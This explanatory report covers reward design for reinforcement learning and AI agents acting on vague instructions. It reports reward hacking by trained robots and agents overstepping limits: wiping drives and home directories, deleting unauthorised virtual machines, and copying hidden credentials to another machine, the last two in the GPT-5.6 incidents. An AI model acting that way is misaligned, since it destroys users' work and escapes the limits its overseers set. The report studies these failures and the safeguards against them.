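A manager may find it easier to choose between two results than to write a formula. Programs that learn from such choices usually need real or simulated runs to compare, and may have to retrain the robot several times to produce them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces a method called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which avoids this by using imagined outcomes.

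In the first stage, a language model proposes what to measure. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro play a stakeholder and a facilitator in a scripted conversation. They list the objectives people might have, drop any they can't measure with the available data, and write a short program to measure each of the rest. They also guess the range each measure could take over a whole run.

In the second stage, the method generates hypothetical outcomes by picking a random value for each measure within its range. A person or a language model compares two outcomes that differ in at most two measures and chooses the better one. A program then looks for weights that fit the choices so far. For the next comparison, the method looks for the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that remain plausible.

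For a warehouse, one question might compare two weeks that differ only in these figures:

| | Late orders | Free space (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Week A | 40 | 150 |
| Week B | 25 | 90 |

A manager who prefers week B would give up 60 cubic metres of free space to avoid 15 late orders, so avoiding each late order is worth more than 4 cubic metres. Shi and Knox's procedure also uses questions about invented outcomes, but it requires the designer to come up with the measures.

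### How well EARS recovers a known reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and controlling autonomous cars on a motorway. Each simulation had two alternative "true" rewards for EARS to recover.

They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced. It checks whether the learned reward and the true one rank the same run higher in every pair drawn from 500 runs. Ignoring ties, the score is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. A score of 1 means the two rewards rank the runs identically, −1 means they rank them in reverse, and 0.9 means they agree on 95 per cent of pairs.

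In the most practical test, a language model made the choices, guided by a description of the goals that a careful person might write. The researchers compared EARS with asking the same model to write a reward directly from the same description:

| True reward | Asking directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: the patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
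| Insulin: the cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Traffic: average speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 |

These are averages of only three repetitions, and several of the differences are small. EARS was much better on one insulin reward and worse on one traffic reward.

The other pandemic reward also penalises tightening the rules while infections are low. EARS scored only 0.32 even with a detailed description generated from the formula itself. It scored 0.73 when choices based on the true formula replaced the language model's. The proposed measures therefore seem to have been adequate, and the language model probably chose poorly between outcomes. The 0.73 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers adapted the formula to imagined outcomes using the same runs on which they later tested EARS.

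When the researchers skipped the first stage and invented outcomes from the simulator's raw data, the scores for the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. Using imagined outcomes was not a handicap, since methods that learned from real runs generally needed at least as many comparisons.

The researchers didn't train any policies on the learned rewards, so a high score doesn't guarantee that such policies would behave well. The 500 test runs came from policies trained on the true reward, so they are unlikely to include any odd behaviour the learned reward might encourage. The theorems on imperfect proxies suggest that a reward can rank nearly all ordinary runs correctly and still be badly wrong about the behaviour that training on it produces.

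No people made the comparisons either. Some of the imagined outcomes may be impossible, such as a week with every aisle blocked and no late orders, and a manager might not know how to judge them.

With EARS, the language model and whoever answers the questions choose the weights and most of the measures, instead of the designer. The result is a weighted sum, so a manager can see that a late order counts as much as 4 cubic metres of space and object if that seems wrong. A missing measure is harder to notice. If the language model does not propose a measure for damaged goods, none of the questions will mention them, and the answers will still look consistent.

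### Rewards that a language model writes and revises

A language model can also write the whole reward as a computer program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes Eureka, a 2023 system that does this in a loop. The language model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward programs. Eureka trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy does best on a separate measure of success. It then gives the model a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes a new batch. The language model is used only to design the reward, so the trained robot doesn't read instructions while it works.

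In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka kept only the best reward and prompted the model to write revisions of it.

The designer still has to provide the measure of success, but it doesn't have to be easy to learn from. For a packing robot, it could be the volume of undamaged goods in the finished bin, while the language model works out which intermediate steps to reward. Any flaw in the measure will affect every round, because the loop keeps whichever reward scores highest by that measure.

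Text2Reward can take a person's written comments on videos of the robot as feedback, and REvolve can use people's choices between videos. Before training, CARD tests a new reward by checking whether it ranks stored successful runs above failed ones.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, asked for a humanoid robot that would walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the simulated robot threw the package, which counted as a success because the package reached the target. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, splits the instruction into subtasks, has a model rate each subtask from images of the robot, and revises the reward to address the failures the model describes. The resulting robot pushed the package as instructed. However, another OpenAI model gave the final ratings of how well the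 robots followed instructions, so the system and its test may miss some of the same failures.

### Which design choices helped

Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh built BIRD, a benchmark for comparing these loops under the same conditions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports tests of six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most searches trained 40 policies. REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart.

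The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of each policy that earned the most of its own reward during training, even if it wasn't the last version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- judging policies by whether they completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

Many of the more elaborate ideas, including several of the researchers' own, had small or uncertain effects. After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, the researchers also added a few simple features to the Reward Design Agent. The two resulting methods ranked first and second overall, even when the comparison excluded the tasks used to develop them.

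Each further round of revision helped less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights. Revision also didn't bring the generated rewards closer to the ones that came with the benchmarks. In one set of 40 comparisons, the distance clearly shrank in one case and grew in ten. Rewards that were closer didn't reliably produce better policies either, so a designer can't judge a generated reward just by comparing it with a hand-written one.

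### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers also watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved naturally in doing so. They mostly agreed about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54). Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores well for simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly for robots that help patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26).

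Of 67 policies trained to make the humanoids walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent on the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To test whether the learning method caused the problem, the researchers wrote simple scripts by hand and got comparable rewards by making the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place. The problem was therefore in the benchmark's reward, and any loop that uses it to choose between policies can favour such behaviour.

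Unnatural movement doesn't always matter. A warehouse manager might accept a robot that hops backwards, as long as the goods arrive safely. A simulated robot that scratched a patient's itch was more worrying. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a separate reward based on human preferences.

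Force is hard to see in a video, so adding a person or a model to watch the clips might not have caught the problem. The automatic judge's completion ratings were about as accurate as people's for poor policies, but its average error roughly doubled for the best ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it least reliable for choosing between good candidates. It also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the result, until the researchers noticed and recorded them again. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't establish how common such problems are.

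### How often generated rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among the rewards that Eureka and URDP generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. URDP is a system related to Eureka that uses a separate method to tune the weights.

| | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| No useful learning signal | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| High reward without completing the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

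In one case, the language model generated a reward for having scissors open. The robot held them slightly open and kept collecting reward without finishing the task, much like a warehouse robot that earns points every day for an empty loading bay. The percentages cover all the generated rewards, including many that the loop would later discard, so the final rewards probably fail less often.

Yang and colleagues don't give a failure rate for their own system, which uses data from earlier training runs to work out which parts of a reward affect success, then prompts the language model to leave out the rest. On six new tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 9 per cent when the language model had to guess which parts mattered and could include terms that sounded relevant but didn't help with learning the task.

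Some failures are easy to detect automatically. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, flag a reward if the average return is above 0.5 but the policy succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. The language model then receives a warning and revises the reward. On a task where an agent had to find a key and open a door, the agent succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time with this procedure, compared with 2.3 per cent when it was rewarded only for finishing.

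It is less clear how much the revision itself contributed. When Wang and colleagues gave the language model the same guidance about common faults before its first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revising. The check also raised false alarms on running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

With these loops, the designer no longer has to write the formula or tune its weights. The important decisions are now how to measure success, or what instructions and images to give the judge. The designer can find a bad formula by comparing the reward with the measure of success, but finding a bad measure requires a separate check that the loop doesn't use, such as a regular inspection for damaged goods.

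## Giving the goal in words to an AI agent

The methods described so far all produce a formula, even when a language model writes it. That can seem out of date now that people can tell an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use software, to "free up storage" on a laptop. The agent works out the rest from general knowledge, without anyone writing a reward function for the job.

This objection is partly right. The agent can infer that a laptop owner wants more free space, whereas a warehouse manager who asks for more storage may want less free space. It can probably also identify caches, temporary files that programs can recreate, as safer to delete than photographs. The designer of a reward function would have to put both facts into the formula.

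### Where the numbers remain

Developers still use rewards to train such agents. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. The model learned to follow instructions precisely and to keep running tests until they passed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. An agent's apparent common sense about other people's files can come partly from a designed reward like this one, and the reward hacking described earlier can occur in this training too.

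An agent also needs a way to judge its progress. On a laptop, the obvious measure is the number of free gigabytes. Like free space in the warehouse, this is a poor proxy on its own, because deleting a gigabyte of family photographs raises it as much as deleting a gigabyte of caches.

Researchers also use rewards to define a good response to an incomplete instruction. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) built a robot that takes requests such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". They define the problem so that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and every other step earns nothing. A discount factor below 1 makes later points worth less. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If another look would raise the chance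 to 95 per cent and the discount factor is 0.9, looking first is worth 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.81, so the robot should look again before answering.

Deleting files requires more certainty. If deleting the right folder earns 1 point and deleting the only copy of something important loses 99, the agent should delete a folder only when it is more than 99 per cent sure it is the right one. Ravichandran and colleagues use a ready-made language model to choose their robot's actions, rather than training the robot on the reward. They treat the model's choices as an approximation to the best policy.

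*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward function from a spoken instruction and a demonstration. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The user says only "Stay away" and demonstrates a path. A language model compares that path with the shortest one, and if the user steered around the laptop, it completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model then marks which measurements matter, and training penalises the learned reward for responding to the others. The method performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier ways of learning rewards from language, and needed as little as about a fifth of the data.

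### What "free up storage" leaves open

Suppose a laptop has a 500-gigabyte disk with 20 gigabytes free, and the agent finds four large groups of files:

| Files | Size (GB) | What the agent can find out | What it may have to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caches | 60 | Programs will recreate them | Nothing |
| Duplicate photos | 40 | Identical copies are in another folder | Whether the user wants both |
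| Phone backup | 90 | It is two years old | Whether the phone still works |
| Raw video | 150 | No other copy is on the disk | Whether the project is finished |

The instruction doesn't specify which of these files matter or whether backups count as clutter. If the phone no longer works, the backup may be the only copy of its contents. The instruction also doesn't specify how much space is enough. If the user needs 70 gigabytes for a software update, the agent can get it from the caches and the duplicates, without deciding which other files matter or whether backups are clutter. Nor does the instruction limit what the agent may do irreversibly.

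*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing details into four kinds: goals, constraints, inputs and context. In the laptop example, the goal is unclear if the user might want a list of suggestions instead of deletions. The amount of space is a missing constraint, the choice of disk is a missing input, and the state of the phone is missing context.

An agent can guess these details, inspect the disk for them or ask the user. Guessing is quickest, but an agent that guesses might start with the largest item and destroy the video. Inspecting takes longer and can't reveal the user's plans. Asking can reveal them, but it interrupts the user.

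The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the user still needs any given item. Programs would take about 20 minutes to recreate the caches, so deleting them carries an expected loss of 1 minute. Replacing the video would take 40 hours of filming, an expected loss of 2 hours. If answering a question takes the user 2 minutes, the agent should delete the caches without asking but ask about the video. Pu and colleagues likewise argue that an agent should ask when the answer is worth more than the interruption, the delay and the loss of trust, though they leave a full calculation to future work.

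### Finding missing details by inspection

Ravichandran and colleagues' robot shows how much an agent can learn by inspecting its surroundings. A language model controls the robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, and records what it has confirmed, what it has ruled out and what is still uncertain. To find the hazardous barrel, the robot searched its map for likely barrels and found three candidates, one of which turned out not to be a barrel. The other two were covered by tarpaulins, so the robot pulled the tarpaulins off and read the signs underneath. One of the barrels contained dangerous chemicals.

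The researchers ran 15 tasks once each, in two indoor settings and one outdoor setting. The robot completed 13 of them (87 per cent). It completed 14 when it received step-by-step instructions, and only three when it had to plan everything in advance and rely on its first search of the map. Because inspection took time, the robot averaged 223 seconds per task, compared with 175 with step-by-step instructions and 115 when it planned in advance.

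With one run per task, the difference between 13 and 14 means little, but the difference between 13 and three is hard to attribute to luck. Describing everything beforehand was also a poor substitute for inspection. A system that wrote general descriptions of all the objects before it knew the task succeeded on only two of the nine laboratory tasks. Its descriptions often lacked the detail the task needed, much as a list of file names and sizes wouldn't show which video is irreplaceable.

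The robot failed twice. In one case, the language model suggested a packing box instead of a cart when the user wanted something to carry a robot outside. In the other, the robot failed to grasp an object.

The researchers assume that the robot can see everything it needs once it looks in the right place. A robot can read a sign on a barrel this way, but an agent can't learn how much space the user considers enough by searching a disk.

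### Whether agents notice and ask

Pu and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether agents ask about missing details. They started with tasks that agents could at least partly complete when given full instructions. The tasks came from three collections: office work in a simulated software company, software repairs, and jobs that require choosing the right software tools. A language model picked out details in each instruction and estimated how much the task depended on each one and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then removed one or two details and had agents attempt the shortened version several times.

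They called a removal *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if every attempt succeeded. The final set of 285 tasks has 121 outcome-critical removals, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers discarded removals that only created a different task. For example, removing the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a complete request to find all users.

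Five models then attempted the tasks with and without a tool for asking a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing details. On the tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100 per cent with full instructions, 47 per cent with details missing and 78 per cent when it could also ask. Other models varied much more in how often they asked:

| | Tool tasks: attempts with a question | Solved without / with asking | Repairs: attempts with a question | Solved without / with asking |
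|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% / 74% | 81% | 69% / 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% / 71% | 11% | 79% / 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% / 65% | 0% | 73% / 72% |

Sonnet readily asked questions on one kind of task but rarely on the other, so an agent's record on one kind of work does not reliably predict whether it will ask on another. Frequent questions also have drawbacks. An AI judge found needless questions in 38 per cent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. On the office tasks, asking improved all five models' results by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

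Agents also asked more or fewer questions depending on what they were told about the user's time. When told that the user was waiting to answer questions, Sonnet asked 266 over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than without asking. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added only about 9 points, which suggests that Sonnet had some sense of which questions mattered most.

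These figures probably make agents look safer than they would be with a real disk. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but a user whose files disappear on the first attempt gains nothing from a successful second one. The main test also deleted details, but in a separate comparison, Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" could cause agents more difficulty than deleting it, because they often made a confident wrong assumption instead of noticing the gap. "Free up storage" is vague in the same way. Newer models have since overtaken all five and may be better at asking for clarification.

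### Slips and misreadings

AI agents have already deleted files that their users wanted to keep. In November 2025, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a project's cache. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran a command that deleted the user's entire D: drive. The immediate cause was that the command named the top level of the drive instead of the cache folder. Google said it was investigating. The user couldn't recover the files, although Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that most of them had copies on another drive.

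In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted several users' home directories, the folders that hold their personal files. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a home directory during a clean-up task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, explained that most cases occurred when Codex had full access to the computer, without a *sandbox* (a barrier that restricts what an agent can change) or an automatic review of risky actions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to redefine $HOME, a name that normally refers to the home directory, to refer to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake, which can happen when a command to delete $HOME runs after the redefinition has failed.

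Both incidents look like mistakes in carrying out a task, and nothing suggests that either agent thought the user wanted an empty drive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of error, which occurred during internal use at the company. A user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

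The two kinds of error differ in whether the harm would remain if every command had done exactly what the agent intended. The Antigravity user would have had a clean cache and no reason to complain, but the owner of machines 5, 6 and 7 would still have lost work. OpenAI attributes the second kind of error to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It found such errors rarely in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, but more often than in GPT-5.5.

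Asking the user before acting helps mainly when the agent has misread the request. Asking "May I delete machines 5, 6 and 7 instead?" would probably have prevented the loss, but asking "May I clear the cache?" would not have saved the D: drive, because the user would have said yes.

Rewards and tests for careful behaviour don't cover every slip either. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work and tested whether it could finish tasks without doing so. Another OpenAI test counts needless requests for confirmation as a fault. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the overwriting test, and OpenAI published that result on 9 July, the day before Shumer lost the files. Leaving a user's edits alone is evidently a different skill from checking which folder $HOME refers to.

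### Limits on irreversible actions

A limit on what an agent can destroy helps with both kinds of error, because it blocks commands based on their effects, whatever the agent's reason for running them. By default, Codex's sandbox allows edits only within the current project, so a command to delete the home directory fails whether the agent confused two folders or judged the user's files to be worthless.

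The limit has to be enforced outside the model. In another case from the GPT-5.6 card, the user had asked only for a job to keep running, but when the job couldn't read its files, the model searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine. An instruction to respect limits might not have stopped it. OpenAI has since changed Codex to check the target of every deletion before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

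Requiring a person to approve every command is less reliable. In July 2026 another Antigravity user lost the contents of a C: drive after asking the agent to delete some working folders. The user's account, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes how people come to trust an agent that has run smoothly for a long time, until they approve its requests routinely. An agent that asks only about irreversible steps gives people more reason to read each request.

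These limits are hard to apply to freeing storage, because the agent has to remove files from all over the disk. Moving files to the recycle bin is easy to reverse, but it frees no space until someone empties the bin. A sensible agent could delete the caches at once, move the video to an external drive and put the duplicates in the bin. If restoring a file takes 2 minutes and there is a 5 per cent chance that the user will want it back, each move takes an average of 6 seconds of the user's time, so the agent needn't ask before each one. It can ask once, with a list of file names and sizes, before emptying the bin.

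This works only if the agent has to use the bin. The deletion commands recorded in the Antigravity and Shumer incidents bypass it, so the software that runs the agent would need to block such commands or replace them with ones that move files to the bin.
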